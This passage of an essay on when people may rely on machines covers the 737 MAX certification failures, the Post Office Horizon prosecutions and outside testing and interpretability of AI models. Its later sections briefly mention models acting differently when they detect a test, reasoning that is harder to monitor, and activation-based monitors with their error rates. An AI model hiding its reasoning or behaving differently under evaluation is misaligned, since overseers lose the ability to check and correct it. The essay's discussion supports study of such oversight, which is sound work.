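- The user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

Coughing blood is a clear example of the fourth. The doctor's contrary reading of the image does not qualify, because the program examined the same image and, at 70%, he is not a comparable authority. Under the rule he should therefore defer, although weighing all the evidence would have led to a biopsy. Lange presents the rule as a version of the total evidence view, but it works more like replacement with exceptions. Hexsel's *Epistemic Authorities, Preemption and Predatory Behavior* reaches a similar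 position starting from replacement, which it partially defends while allowing people to disagree with authorities in a limited range of cases.

The fourth exception is also hard to apply to an opaque system, because the user may not know what the system considered. Cautious users will seldom invoke it, while overconfident users will invoke it whenever they disagree. Lange suggests giving the system the missing information and asking again. This is easy with a language model, but the new answer may reflect the user's evident doubt as well as the new information.

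Lange expects the rule to preserve experts' skills, since they must stay alert for exceptions. Some evidence suggests that staying engaged improves decisions. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) cites an experiment by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people who followed AI recommendations without scrutiny made worse decisions than those who kept thinking about the reasoning. But a doctor who defers in 99 cases out of 100 may get too little practice to recognise the one exception.

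Lange thinks few current systems qualify as authorities. To qualify, a system would need sustained accuracy in its field, continuing checks on its reliability and some way for users to notice when they should not defer. Narrow medical imaging programs come closest, provided they have gone through rigorous clinical trials. A general-purpose language model would have to meet these conditions separately for each subject, so a user could have good reason to defer to it on drug interactions but not on her legal rights.

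## Institutions that certify machines and courts that presume they work

Few patients will read the trials that might justify deferring to a program, so most rely on an institution that has read them, such as a medical regulator. An institution can vouch for a machine by certifying it, which means formally stating that it meets a standard. The hospital physicist can also vouch for the program, but a regulator has several advantages over him.

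A regulator can demand test results and design documents that a maker would never show a customer. It can publish the standard it applies, so outsiders can see what an approval covers and object if the standard is too weak. If a maker hides a problem, the regulator can fine it or take the machine off the market, while the physicist can only withdraw his recommendation. When he retires, much of what he knows about the program is lost, whereas a regulator keeps its files and somebody else takes over the work.

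A regulator can also pool records from many users. Suppose 50 hospitals each scan 60 patients with tumours in a year, and the program misses none. By the rule of three, one hospital's record puts an upper limit of 5% on the chance of a miss, and the combined records lower that limit to 0.1%. Pooling also exposes rare faults sooner. If the program misses one tumour in 1,000, a single hospital will see a miss about once in 17 years and may well attribute it to chance. The 50 hospitals together will see about three a year, and someone comparing the reports may notice that all the misses involved the same type of scanner.

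The drawback of relying on one regulator's judgement is that a mistake can affect every hospital in the country, whereas a physicist's mistake affects only one.

### How an aircraft gets its certificate

Civil aviation has one of the most developed certification systems. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must issue a type certificate for a new aircraft's design before airlines can carry passengers in the aircraft. The maker and the FAA first agree which regulations apply, and the FAA writes special conditions for features that the regulations do not cover. The maker then proposes how to show that the design meets each requirement, such as by a calculation, a laboratory test or a flight test.

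Engineers list the aircraft's functions and grade how severe the consequences would be if each one failed. The grade determines how improbable the failure must be and how many objectives the programmers must meet under DO-178C, the industry's standard for aircraft software.

| Worst effect of the failure | Highest acceptable probability per flight hour | Software level | Objectives |
|---|---|---|---|
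| Catastrophic (normally the loss of the aircraft) | 1 in 1 billion | A | 71 |
| Hazardous (serious or fatal injuries to a few people) | 1 in 10 million | B | 69 |
| Major (much more work for the crew, possible injuries) | 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 |
| Minor (slightly more work for the crew) | 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 |

The objectives concern how people write and check the software, not how often it fails, because no practical test could show that a program fails less than once in a billion hours. At level A, for example, testers must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If a program acts only when three conditions all hold, this takes four tests: one in which all three hold, and three in which a different one does not. With ten such conditions it takes 11 tests, while trying every combination would take 1,024.

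These checks compare a program with its written requirements. They are much less likely to reveal that the requirements are wrong, or that someone has rated a failure as less serious than it is.

FAA pilots fly the aircraft before the agency issues a type certificate. The maker needs another certificate for its production line, and each finished aircraft needs its own.

### Reporting what goes wrong

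The FAA keeps collecting evidence after it approves a design. Manufacturers must report certain dangerous failures within 24 hours of identifying them, and airlines must report many faults they find in service. If the FAA sees a pattern, it can issue an airworthiness directive, which requires a repair or an operating limit for every aircraft of that type. A separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents, so the FAA is not the only judge of its approvals.

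People tend to hide their own mistakes, which makes a safety record look better than it should. To counter this, NASA has run a confidential reporting scheme for pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally does not penalise people for unintentional violations they report within ten days.

Incident reporting works only if the reports include the details that matter. On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX left Bali with a faulty sensor, and its software repeatedly pushed the nose down. The crew switched off the motor that adjusts the horizontal stabiliser on the tail and landed safely in Jakarta. According to the Indonesian investigators' final report (2019), the captain wrote up some instrument disagreements and a warning light. He did not mention that the control column had shaken to warn of a stall, or that the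 crew had switched off the motor. Engineers worked on the faults he had listed. The next morning, the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing everyone on board.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward on the wing, and in some extreme manoeuvres they made the nose rise too easily. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System, or MCAS, to push the nose down. In the first design, MCAS acted only in high-speed manoeuvres detected by two kinds of sensor, and could move the stabiliser by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to lower speeds. It could now act on readings from a single sensor, which measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air, and could move the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees repeatedly.

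Boeing graded an unwanted activation of the 737 MAX's MCAS software in normal flight as "major", not "catastrophic", because it assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react within about four seconds. Because of that grade, Boeing did not have to do a more detailed analysis, which might have shown how much depended on one sensor. The software seems to have done what its requirements specified, so checking the code more thoroughly would not have helped.

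The FAA was poorly placed to correct the grade. American law allows it to delegate certification work to a maker's own employees. Boeing's unit for this work had about 1,500 people, and an FAA office of fewer than 50 oversaw them. By November 2016, the FAA had delegated 87% of the certification plans for the MAX to that unit, according to the US Transportation Department's inspector general. The FAA had good reasons to delegate, since the maker's engineers know the design best and the agency could not afford to employ enough people to repeat their work. But the unit's employees depended on Boeing for their careers. In a 2016 internal survey cited in the House Transportation Committee's final report on the MAX (2020), 39% of those who replied said they had experienced undue pressure.

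The FAA also lacked important facts:

- The inspector general found that Boeing had first presented MCAS as a small change to an existing system. FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 extension, but key certification engineers did not, and nor did the officials who decided how much training pilots needed.
- In 2012 a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a simulator, and had called the result catastrophic. The House committee found that Boeing had not told the FAA.
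- Boeing asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the FAA agreed. In a 2021 settlement with prosecutors, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about the system.

Boeing had a strong commercial reason to keep training short. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the MAX required simulator training.

The good records of earlier aircraft made these gaps easier to overlook, although those records came from conditions that differed in important ways. The FAA approved the MAX as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967, so much of its scrutiny went to the parts that Boeing said were new. An earlier version of MCAS had flown on a military tanker, but that version compared two sensors. Boeing based its assumption about pilots on their long experience with an older fault, in which the stabiliser moves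 continuously until someone stops it. But MCAS stopped and started, while other alarms warned the crew of unreliable speed and height readings.

After the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the stabiliser motor. An internal FAA analysis in December 2018 estimated that, without a software fix, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the fix. In March 2019 a second MAX crashed in Ethiopia, killing 157 people. Its crew had switched off the motor, but the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the stabiliser by hand.

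Regulators in China and Europe grounded the Boeing 737 MAX before the FAA did, which shows one benefit of having several regulators that can act independently. The FAA's grounding lasted 20 months. In December 2020, Congress passed a law that requires manufacturers to disclose more about systems like MCAS and gives the FAA more control over which of their employees may act on the agency's behalf.

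### Horizon and the missing money

The British Post Office ran an accounting system called Horizon, vouched for it and used its output to prosecute people. It began installing Horizon, which Fujitsu supplied, in its branches in 1999. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who ran most of these branches, used Horizon to record sales and cash. At the end of each accounting period, they compared the cash in the branch with the amount Horizon showed.

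Horizon sometimes recorded the same transaction more than once. In October 2015, a sub-postmaster was moving £8,000 in cash to a small branch in Dalmellington, Scotland. The screen did not clear after the transfer, so the sub-postmaster pressed the key again. Horizon recorded the £8,000 four times, and the branch appeared to be missing £24,000. Fujitsu traced 112 such duplicates at 88 branches, going back to 2010. Other faults also produced wrong balances, and Fujitsu's staff could change a branch's records remotely without the sub-postmaster's knowledge.

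Sub-postmasters' contracts made them liable for losses caused by their own carelessness or error, but the Post Office generally treated a shortfall as theirs to repay unless they could explain it. They had to accept the accounts before they could trade in the next period. Some signed figures they knew did not match their cash so that they could open the next morning, and prosecutors charged them with false accounting. The Post Office told many of them that nobody else was having such problems. Each sub-postmaster saw only their own branch's records, while the Post Office and Fujitsu had the records of every branch.

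Seema Misra, who ran a Post Office branch in Surrey, stood trial in October 2010 for stealing about £74,000. Her lawyers argued that the Horizon accounting system might be at fault, and a Fujitsu engineer testified about its reliability. Days before the trial, Fujitsu had described to the Post Office a bug that affected balances at dozens of branches, but nobody told the defence. Solicitors Journal's *reimagining access to justice in a digital age* points out that sub-postmasters lacked the expertise in computing or forensic accounting to find such faults themselves. The jury convicted Misra, and she went to prison while pregnant. In 2013 a barrister advised the Post Office that the same engineer had failed to disclose bugs he knew about and that it should not use him as an expert witness again. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's conviction in 2021.

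Between 1999 and 2015, according to the Law Gazette, courts convicted more than 900 sub-postmasters of theft, fraud and false accounting on evidence from the Post Office's Horizon system. Lawal, Paul and colleagues (2025) recount in *PROBabLE Futures Submission in response to Call for Evidence* that both the Post Office and Fujitsu assured courts that the system was robust. Individual challenges failed, and the faults became public only when about 550 sub-postmasters sued together and their experts got access to Fujitsu's records of known errors. In December 2019 Mr Justice Fraser, the judge in that case, found that defects in Horizon could cause unexplained discrepancies in branch accounts. Parliament quashed most of the remaining convictions by statute in 2024.

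The Post Office was poorly placed to vouch for its computers. It was not independent, it stood to lose money if sub-postmasters were right, and it rarely faced consequences for being wrong. English courts nevertheless presumed that the computers worked.

### How the presumption arose

From 1984 the law was stricter. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act barred a statement in a computer-produced document as evidence unless the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds to think improper use of the computer had made it inaccurate. The party also had to show that the computer had been working properly at all material times, or that any malfunction had not affected the document.

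In 1995 the head of criminal law at the Post Office wrote to the Law Commission, which recommends legal reforms in England and Wales. In the letter, which the Law Gazette quotes, the official called section 69 "somewhat onerous from a prosecution viewpoint" and proposed a presumption that the machine was in working order. The official also mentioned that the Post Office might need computerised accounts to prosecute sub-postmasters.

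The commission recommended repeal in 1997. It thought that most computer errors were either immediately obvious or caused by data entry mistakes. That may be true of a broken till, but a duplicated transfer in Horizon was neither kind of error. The commission also expected the presumption to be easy to rebut. Lawal and colleagues trace the presumption to an older rule that courts assume mechanical instruments are in order unless somebody shows otherwise.

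Parliament repealed section 69 with effect from 2000, and a common-law presumption that the computer was operating correctly took its place. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that the presumption is rebuttable. If a defendant can show that the software may not have been working properly, the party relying on the evidence must prove that it was.

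In principle, a defendant needs only to raise a real doubt about whether the machine worked, but the evidence for that doubt is in the error logs, the program's code and the records of other branches, which the prosecution or its supplier usually holds. A defendant needs these records to show that there may be a fault, yet courts were reluctant to order their disclosure without some sign of one. Even a defendant who got the records would have had to pay an expert to read them.

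Section 69 might not have saved the sub-postmasters, because courts had not demanded much proof under it. In 1993, for example, the House of Lords accepted a store detective's evidence that a shop's tills were working. Fujitsu's staff were willing to tell courts that Horizon was reliable, and a judge might well have accepted a statement from them. Section 69 would at least have made the prosecution address Horizon's reliability in every case, which might have led some defence lawyers to ask about errors.

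### The law in late 2026

In January 2025 the Ministry of Justice asked for views on whether to change the presumption. It proposed to limit any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detector. It would keep the presumption for evidence that a device merely captures or records, in which it included text messages, photographs and breathalyser readouts. Sam De Silva, a technology lawyer, told the Law Gazette that this line might be hard to draw, because even simple devices now contain software. A breathalyser does calculate its result, but technicians can calibrate it against a known standard, which is a better reason to treat it differently.

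The consultation closed in April 2025 without producing agreement. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, tried to bring section 69 back through the Victims and Courts Bill. She argued that the presumption had in effect reversed the burden of proof in some criminal cases (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). She withdrew that amendment and returned in March with a narrower one, which would have abolished the presumption but let a court admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody reasonably could, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable.

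The Lords debated this version on 10 March (Parallel Parliament, *All 10 Parliamentary debates in the Lords on 10th Mar 2026*, 2026). Lord Beamish, who had campaigned for the sub-postmasters, said the Post Office was still defending old convictions, now in a case about Capture, the faulty system that some branches used before Horizon. Baroness Kidron asked how a defendant without access to a system could show what was wrong with it. The justice minister, Baroness Levitt, accepted there was a problem but preferred to deal with it through court rules, which are quicker to write and easier to correct than a statute. The rules would require extra disclosure and other safeguards where computer evidence could decide an issue. Chakrabarti withdrew her amendment, and the bill became law that spring without it.

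The work then passed to the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee, the committee of judges and lawyers that writes the rules for criminal courts. The minutes of its *Meeting on Friday 1st May, 2026* (2026) show that it approved draft rules on computer records that combine what people typed in with what the system produced. Ministers were to discuss the draft with the peers who had spoken in the debate. But *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made in June and most of which took effect on 5 October, contain nothing on computer evidence.

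The presumption therefore remains the law in England and Wales. New rules may make it easier to rebut, but they are unlikely to abolish it. At its June meeting, the Criminal Procedure Rule Committee agreed that its rules could not determine whether expert evidence is admissible, because the common law governs that. The presumption is also a common-law rule, so ending it would probably take an Act of Parliament or a decision by a senior court.

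### The case for keeping some presumption

Levitt told the Lords that an estimated 90% of criminal cases involve some computer evidence for the prosecution. Most of it is uncontroversial, such as CCTV footage or notes from hospital emergency departments. Without the presumption, prosecutors would have to prove that each device had worked, and Levitt, a former defence lawyer, said defence lawyers would make them do so. In a rape case, the main evidence might be messages on a social media platform owned by a company abroad. British police could not compel that company to confirm that its computers were working, so some prosecutions might collapse.

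This argument is strong against requiring full proof in every case, but weaker against Chakrabarti's second amendment, which would have let in evidence that nobody challenged. Levitt answered that even this version would catch routine material, such as a single downloaded phone message. Lord Arbuthnot, another campaigner for the sub-postmasters, had said earlier in the debate that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and that their criminal courts still function. He relied on a summary Levitt had sent him, and she said the comparisons needed more work.

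A presumption can also be true of nearly every output and still mislead a court. Suppose, using invented figures, that 12,000 branches produce monthly accounts, or 144,000 a year, and the software gets 99.9% of them right. If every mistake creates a false shortfall, there will be 144 a year. If dishonest staff cause another 100 shortfalls, the software will have caused about 59% of the total. Prosecutors looked at branches because they had shortfalls, and an account with a shortfall is much more likely to be wrong than one picked at random, so the 99.9% rate for all accounts doesn't apply to the cases that reached them.

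It seems sensible to presume that a clock on a CCTV camera is right until somebody gives a reason to doubt it. The argument is much weaker for a complex accounting system when the alleged loss appears only in its output. Lawal and colleagues propose three levels of scrutiny, with the least for simple devices that a regulator already oversees and the most for AI systems whose outputs are probabilities. They also want makers and prosecutors to hand over error reports, update records, transaction logs and details of any remote access. For defendants like Misra, the timing of that disclosure matters as much as who bears the burden of proof, because a right to see the error log is of little use if they must first prove that it contains something relevant.

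The presumption that computers work and prosecutors who withheld evidence both contributed to the Horizon convictions, though some respondents to the consultation blamed only the prosecutors. The presumption meant that the Post Office could usually win without evidence that Horizon worked, and the Post Office's silence about known bugs kept defendants from showing that Horizon might be faulty.

### Outside testing of AI models

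Britain and the United States have no equivalent of a type certificate for language models. Outside organisations test some of the most capable models, mostly under agreements with the developers. They include government bodies, Britain's AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and private organisations such as METR and Apollo Research. The European Union requires developers of the most capable models to evaluate them for serious risks, and its voluntary code of practice asks them to use independent evaluators in most cases. A California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large developers to disclose how much outside evaluators took part in their risk assessments, but does not require them to use any.

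A tester with the same access as a customer can only send the model questions and tasks. More useful access may include a version that does not refuse dangerous requests, the model's written reasoning, and details of the safeguards around it. In 2025 OpenAI gave AISI several of these to test its protections against biological misuse, and AISI reported more than a dozen weaknesses to the company. Testers rarely get everything an aircraft regulator could demand, such as the full training data or the right to inspect the developer's internal records.

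Outside evaluators may also depend on what the developer tells them. When METR assessed OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, it could read the model's reasoning and send OpenAI written questions. METR concluded that the model was unlikely to pose certain catastrophic risks, partly on the basis of answers it could not fully check. OpenAI also reviewed the report before METR published it. A user who relies on such a report is therefore relying on the developer as well as the evaluator.

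A favourable report is more credible if the tester would also have published an unfavourable one. AISI has some claim to credibility here because its researchers published the October 2026 investigation of Mythos 5, which reflected badly on the model and described an incident in AISI's own test. A tester whose access depends on the developer's goodwill has a reason to be lenient, much as Boeing's employees did when they acted for the FAA. Readers can look for a statement of who paid for the work and whether the developer could block or edit the findings.

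Tests for dangerous abilities are easier to interpret when the model succeeds. If it breaks into a simulated company network, it can do so at least under those conditions. If it fails, the testers may have had too little time or the wrong tools, and someone else may succeed a month later with the same model. Tests of how a model chooses to behave are also hard to interpret because the model may act differently when it detects a test.

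Even a representative test with a perfect result has limited value for a widely used model. If the model takes no forbidden action in 600 independent runs, the rule of three puts an upper limit of 0.5% on the rate of such actions. Over a million similar tasks a day, that limit would still allow up to 5,000 forbidden actions. The result also covers only the version tested, and developers often change a model between the outside test and its release.

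Most of these tests check whether a model will help with weapons or cyberattacks, or behave in ways that escape human control. A good result may reassure a government that the model is safe to release. But it gives an accountant almost no evidence about whether the model's answers on tax law are correct, just as an aircraft's certificate does not show that its flights will leave on time.

Incident reporting for AI models has a similar gap. California's law requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, but it covers only the most serious kinds, such as deaths that result from a loss of control over a model. If a model gives 50 accountants the same wrong answer, each may correct it and move on, and nobody is required to collect the 50 cases.

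## Looking inside the machine, or checking its outputs

A regulator can demand an aircraft's design documents, but nobody can read a large language model's calculations as an engineer reads a design. Philosophers disagree about whether somebody has to look inside such a system before users can reasonably rely on its results. For some tasks, users don't need to settle this question because they can check the results.

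### Computational reliabilism

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Durán and Formanek argue that researchers can be justified in believing the result of a computer simulation even if nobody has followed the steps that produced it. Their view, computational reliabilism, adapts process reliabilism by treating the simulation as the process that has to be reliable.

People can rarely follow every step a program takes. A program with 100 independent yes-or-no branches has about 10³⁰ possible paths, and testing them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years. Julian Newman objected that software built from well-organised modules is not opaque. Durán and Formanek reply that good engineering itself creates some opacity, because programmers design modules so that others can use them without knowing how they work inside.

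Unlike ordinary process reliabilism, computational reliabilism requires researchers to have reasons to think that their methods for testing a simulation are reliable. Those methods may depend on others in turn. For example, a simulation of how neighbourhoods become segregated may need random numbers, so somebody has to establish that the random-number generator works. Durán and Formanek admit that they cannot say where this chain ends.

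They list four sources of support for a simulation's reliability:

- Verification and validation. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly. Validation compares its results with the real world, such as the damage to a car in an actual crash test.
- Robustness analysis. Researchers build several models with different structures and see whether they all predict the same thing. If only one does, the prediction may be a quirk of that model.
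- A history of successes and failures. Methods that work well tend to stay in use, and programmers learn to avoid those that fail.
- Expert knowledge. The people who build and use the simulation understand the subject and the limits of the method.

Durán and Formanek consider expert knowledge weak on its own because it can be idiosyncratic. They consider verification and validation stronger, but offer no way to measure how much support each source gives.

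A history of successes is a track record, and expert knowledge often reaches users through people who vouch for the program. Verification, however, requires somebody to examine the equations and often the code. Computational reliabilism therefore supports the claim that users need not inspect a program themselves, but it does not support the claim that a track record and vouching are enough when nobody has inspected any of it.

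### Programs that learn from data

Engineers can check whether a simulation solves its equations, but a program that learns to recognise tumours from examples has no equation for a tumour. Durán (2025), in *Beyond transparency*, extends the theory to such programs by sorting the evidence into three types of "reliability indicator". The first, technical performance, includes accuracy on new data and how the developers collected and handled data. The second, scientific practice, concerns whether the program builds on accepted concepts and theories. The third, the social construction of reliability, includes debate, replication and trials by other researchers. Durán thinks neither of the first two is enough without the others.

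In 2016, for example, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a neural network on about 1,850 identity photographs, some of which showed people convicted of crimes or wanted by the police. Given one photograph from each group, the network rated the supposed criminal as more likely to be a criminal about 95% of the time. When Wu and Zhang retrained it with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, so it had apparently found a real difference between the two sets of photographs. Durán objects that this is still no reason to believe someone is a criminal because of their face. What counts as a crime depends on laws and social conditions, and nothing in the network connects facial features with an accepted account of crime.

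Durán's favourable example is BenevolentAI, a system that combined research papers with data on genes, diseases and drugs. In early 2020 it helped researchers identify baricitinib, an arthritis drug, as a possible treatment for COVID-19. The system used accepted biology, and other scientists then debated its suggestion, warning that the drug might weaken patients' defences against other viruses. Randomised trials later found that baricitinib reduced deaths among hospital patients. Doctors then did not need to know how reliable BenevolentAI was, because the trials had tested the drug itself.

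### The case for transparency

Supporters of transparency want people to be able to see what produces a system's outputs. They argue that a program can have a good record for a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues demonstrated this in 2016 by deliberately training a program to tell wolves from huskies using photographs in which all the wolves, and none of the huskies, were in snow. The program learned to detect snow. The researchers then showed 27 students ten of its predictions, eight of which were correct. Ten students trusted the program at first, but only three did after seeing which parts of each picture had affected the prediction.

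The network trained on identity photographs may have had a similar flaw. The pictures of criminals came from the police and the others from the internet, and critics suggested that the network had learned to detect a slight smile. Durán uses this network to argue that transparency is not enough, but transparency can still be useful, since people would have had a specific reason to distrust the network if they had known that it was responding to smiles.

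Knowing which cues a program uses can also help people predict its failures. An engineer who knows that a face-recognition program relies on the shape of the mouth can predict that it will do badly on people in surgical masks. Someone who has seen only the program's past results may not discover this weakness until it makes errors.

Transparency also lets people contest decisions. NarxCare, an American program that scores patients' risk of misusing drugs, wrongly flagged a woman because her pets' prescriptions were listed under her name. She could easily have corrected this without seeing the code if someone had shown her the prescriptions behind the score. Durán recommends that doctors check the patient's history in such cases, but they too need to know which part to check.

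The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argues that people should not use black-box programs for high-stakes decisions, such as those in medicine, but should use models simple enough to understand directly.

### The pneumonia model and asthma

The best-known medical example is probably a 1990s project that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat low-risk patients at home. A neural network was the most accurate method they tried. But another program, trained on the same records, produced rules that people could read, including one that asthma lowered a patient's risk of dying.

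The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the extra treatment made them less likely to die than other patients. Using the prediction to decide on treatment would have been dangerous. Suppose that 5% of patients with asthma die with intensive care and 20% would die at home. A program that predicts 5% will look accurate on old records, but if a hospital sends these patients home because of it, four times as many will die.

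The researchers decided not to use the neural network. They could have corrected its treatment of asthma, but they worried that it had learned other dangerous patterns that nobody had noticed. In 2015 Caruana and colleagues trained a model that doctors could inspect and edit. Doctors could see on a graph how the model treated each factor, and they could change that treatment. The model was at least as accurate as the opaque methods in the comparison.

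Durán treats the pneumonia model as a case where good technical performance and scientific practice were not enough. The model was statistically accurate, but doctors expected a risk score to assume the same care for everyone. On this view, the missing support was social, since the model did not fit the assumptions of its intended users. That seems right but incomplete, because doctors could object to the asthma rule only because they had seen it in a readable program.

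The researchers might also have found the problem without opening the network, by entering the same patient's data with and without asthma and comparing the scores. The 2015 version of the data had 46 factors, so testing each one this way would be quick, and there are only 1,035 pairs to test. Doctors would still have to judge which results made medical sense. This test is much harder to run on a program that reads scans, because a single pixel has no medical meaning.

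### How users read the output

Schmidt and Blatt (2026), in *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results*, object that Durán and Formanek assess the wrong process. A belief depends on how a person interprets a program's output as well as on how the program produced it. Suppose a robot's camera screen shows "door, 100%", and 90% of the objects with that label are doors. A novice who always believes the label will be wrong in 10% of cases, while a trained operator who spots two-thirds of the mistakes will be wrong in about 4% of the cases she accepts.

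Their main example is a rescue robot from the German research project KIARA, which maps radiation in places such as a suspected bomb laboratory. The robot is designed to detect radiation from solid objects, but in a contaminated laboratory the radiation may come from something else. A police officer who doesn't know this may misread a clear map and walk into danger.

Durán accepts that the process includes both the algorithm and the setting in which people design, use and maintain it. Schmidt and Blatt reply that Durán does not work out what follows from this. For example, a program's test results may not apply to a new group of users, even if the inputs are the same.

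Schmidt and Blatt also argue that a justified belief requires more reliability when the stakes are higher, a point Durán and Formanek do not discuss. People do demand more of a radiation map than of a film recommendation. But higher stakes change how reliable the map must be before anyone acts on it, without affecting its actual reliability. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) similarly hold that a justified belief in a diagnosis is not enough for a doctor to act on, because she must also work out what would be best for the patient.

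Another objection is that people who assess a program need some knowledge of how it works. Alvarado (2024), in *Challenges for Computational Reliabilism*, questions whether a program's reliability can be separated from its internal features, and whether reliabilism can deal with opacity about errors. Schmidt and Blatt agree that certifiers, at least, need what they call a construction model, which describes a system's main parts, how they interact, the problems its developers expect and what they have done about them. This model gives certifiers more information than a track record does, though much less than a full explanation of every output would.

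Durán responds to the problem of errors by separating random ones from systematic ones. If a serious error recurs when someone runs the program again under similar conditions, it is probably systematic. This test can identify a temporary hardware glitch, but ordinary software will usually repeat any mistake when given the same input. The test is also weak for language models, whose output is partly random. If a fault produces a dangerous answer in one run out of ten, the chance of seeing it in both of two runs is only 1 in 100.

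When a program makes systematic errors, Durán suggests suspending judgement only in the conditions that cause them. For example, people could stop relying on a face-recognition program for masked faces but keep using it for uncovered ones. This is sensible if they know which conditions cause the errors, but they may need to look inside the program to find out.

### What inspection could deliver in late 2026

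Interpretability researchers try to explain what happens inside a neural network as it turns an input into an output through many layers of calculation. They study the intermediate numbers, called activations. For years, Anthropic's interpretability team mainly tried to fully explain the mechanisms behind a model's behaviour. In December, Lindsey (2026) explained in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

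One reason for the change is that models are becoming harder to supervise by reading their written reasoning. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's team is therefore working on tools that monitor activations directly. Some of these tools translate activations into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors based on them in its products. The team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. It also uses interpretability to investigate incidents, including the one in the AISI cybersecurity test.

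A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had shifted from ambitious attempts to reverse-engineer networks to methods that help with particular safety problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

An imperfect monitor can still be useful. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 run in 1,000, and a monitor catches 80% of those runs but also raises an alarm in 1% of the others. Only about 7% of its alarms will be real, but among runs with no alarm, the rate of misbehaviour falls to about 1 in 5,000. This calculation depends on the monitor's error rates, which developers can estimate only for kinds of misbehaviour they know how to produce or recognise.

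Most users cannot inspect a model's activations themselves. They learn the results of any inspection from the developer or an outside tester, so they still have to decide how much to trust that source.

### When a plausible explanation misleads

An explanation of a program usually comes from a second program. Durán and Jongsma point out that this second program may be opaque too. A doctor may see a coloured map showing which parts of a mole affected a diagnosis, but the map alone gives her no reason to believe it is accurate.

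Adebayo and colleagues tested this worry in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced the numbers a network had learned with random ones, which destroyed its ability to recognise anything. Some widely used methods still produced nearly the same maps. Those maps mostly traced the outlines of objects, so they looked sensible whether or not the network worked.

A simplified explanation can also fail in the cases where a user needs it. Suppose a program is wrong in 2% of cases, and a short list of rules predicts its output in 95% of cases. The rules could match almost all of the program's correct answers but predict none of its errors. A doctor who studied the rules would understand how the program gets answers right but would not know when to expect a wrong one.

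People can test explanation methods, so Durán and Jongsma are too pessimistic when they conclude that transparency only moves the problem from the program to its explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues knew that their program detected snow, so they could see that their explanation method had found the right cue. A method that has found many planted cues like this has a track record people can judge it by. Rudin's alternative, a model that people can read directly, needs no second program to explain it. This worked well for pneumonia records with 46 factors, but nobody has built a comparably readable model that can do everything a large language model does.

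### Checking the answer instead

A user who can check an answer does not need to know how the machine found it. If a program factors 8,633 into 89 × 97, anyone can multiply the two numbers to confirm that the answer is correct, even if the program is unreliable.

Most checks are less certain, and how far to trust an answer that passes depends on how often the program is right. Suppose a check accepts every right answer and one wrong answer in ten. If the program is right 95% of the time, only about 0.5% of the answers that pass are wrong. On harder questions, where the program is right 5% of the time, about two-thirds of the answers that pass are wrong. Letting the program try again until an answer passes does not lower that share, because each new attempt has the same chances.

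If a check never accepts a wrong answer, the user can rely on any answer that passes, even if the program fails 999 times out of 1,000. Formal proof checking comes close to this ideal.

### A proof found by Claude

In a language such as Lean, mathematicians or machines can write a theorem and its proof precisely enough for a computer to check every step against fixed rules. The kernel, the part of the checker that decides whether each step is valid, is small enough for specialists to examine. It applies the same rules whether a proof comes from an opaque model or a mathematician.

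On 2 December 2026, Anthropic published a proof by Claude that settles the invariant subspace problem, which had been open for decades. An operator is a rule for moving the points of a space. When a globe spins, every point on its axis stays on the axis, so the axis is an invariant subspace of the rotation. The problem is whether every operator of a certain well-behaved kind on a Hilbert space, an infinite-dimensional version of ordinary space, has a closed invariant subspace other than the single point zero and the whole space. Claude constructed an operator of this kind that has none.

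*GCY's audit of Anthropic's claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) describes an outside check of the Lean version. The auditors rebuilt the proof and found no missing steps and no assumptions beyond Lean's three standard axioms. They also ran it through three checkers, written in C++, Rust and Lean. The same programming mistake is unlikely to appear in all three, but a flaw in the logical rules they share would affect them all.

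The auditors also had to confirm that the formal theorem stated the intended problem. Mathematicians had already found operators like Claude's on some Banach spaces, a broader class of spaces that have lengths but need not have angles. If the Lean theorem had allowed any Banach space, the checkers would have accepted a valid proof of an old result. The auditors traced every definition in the statement and confirmed that the theorem was about Hilbert spaces.

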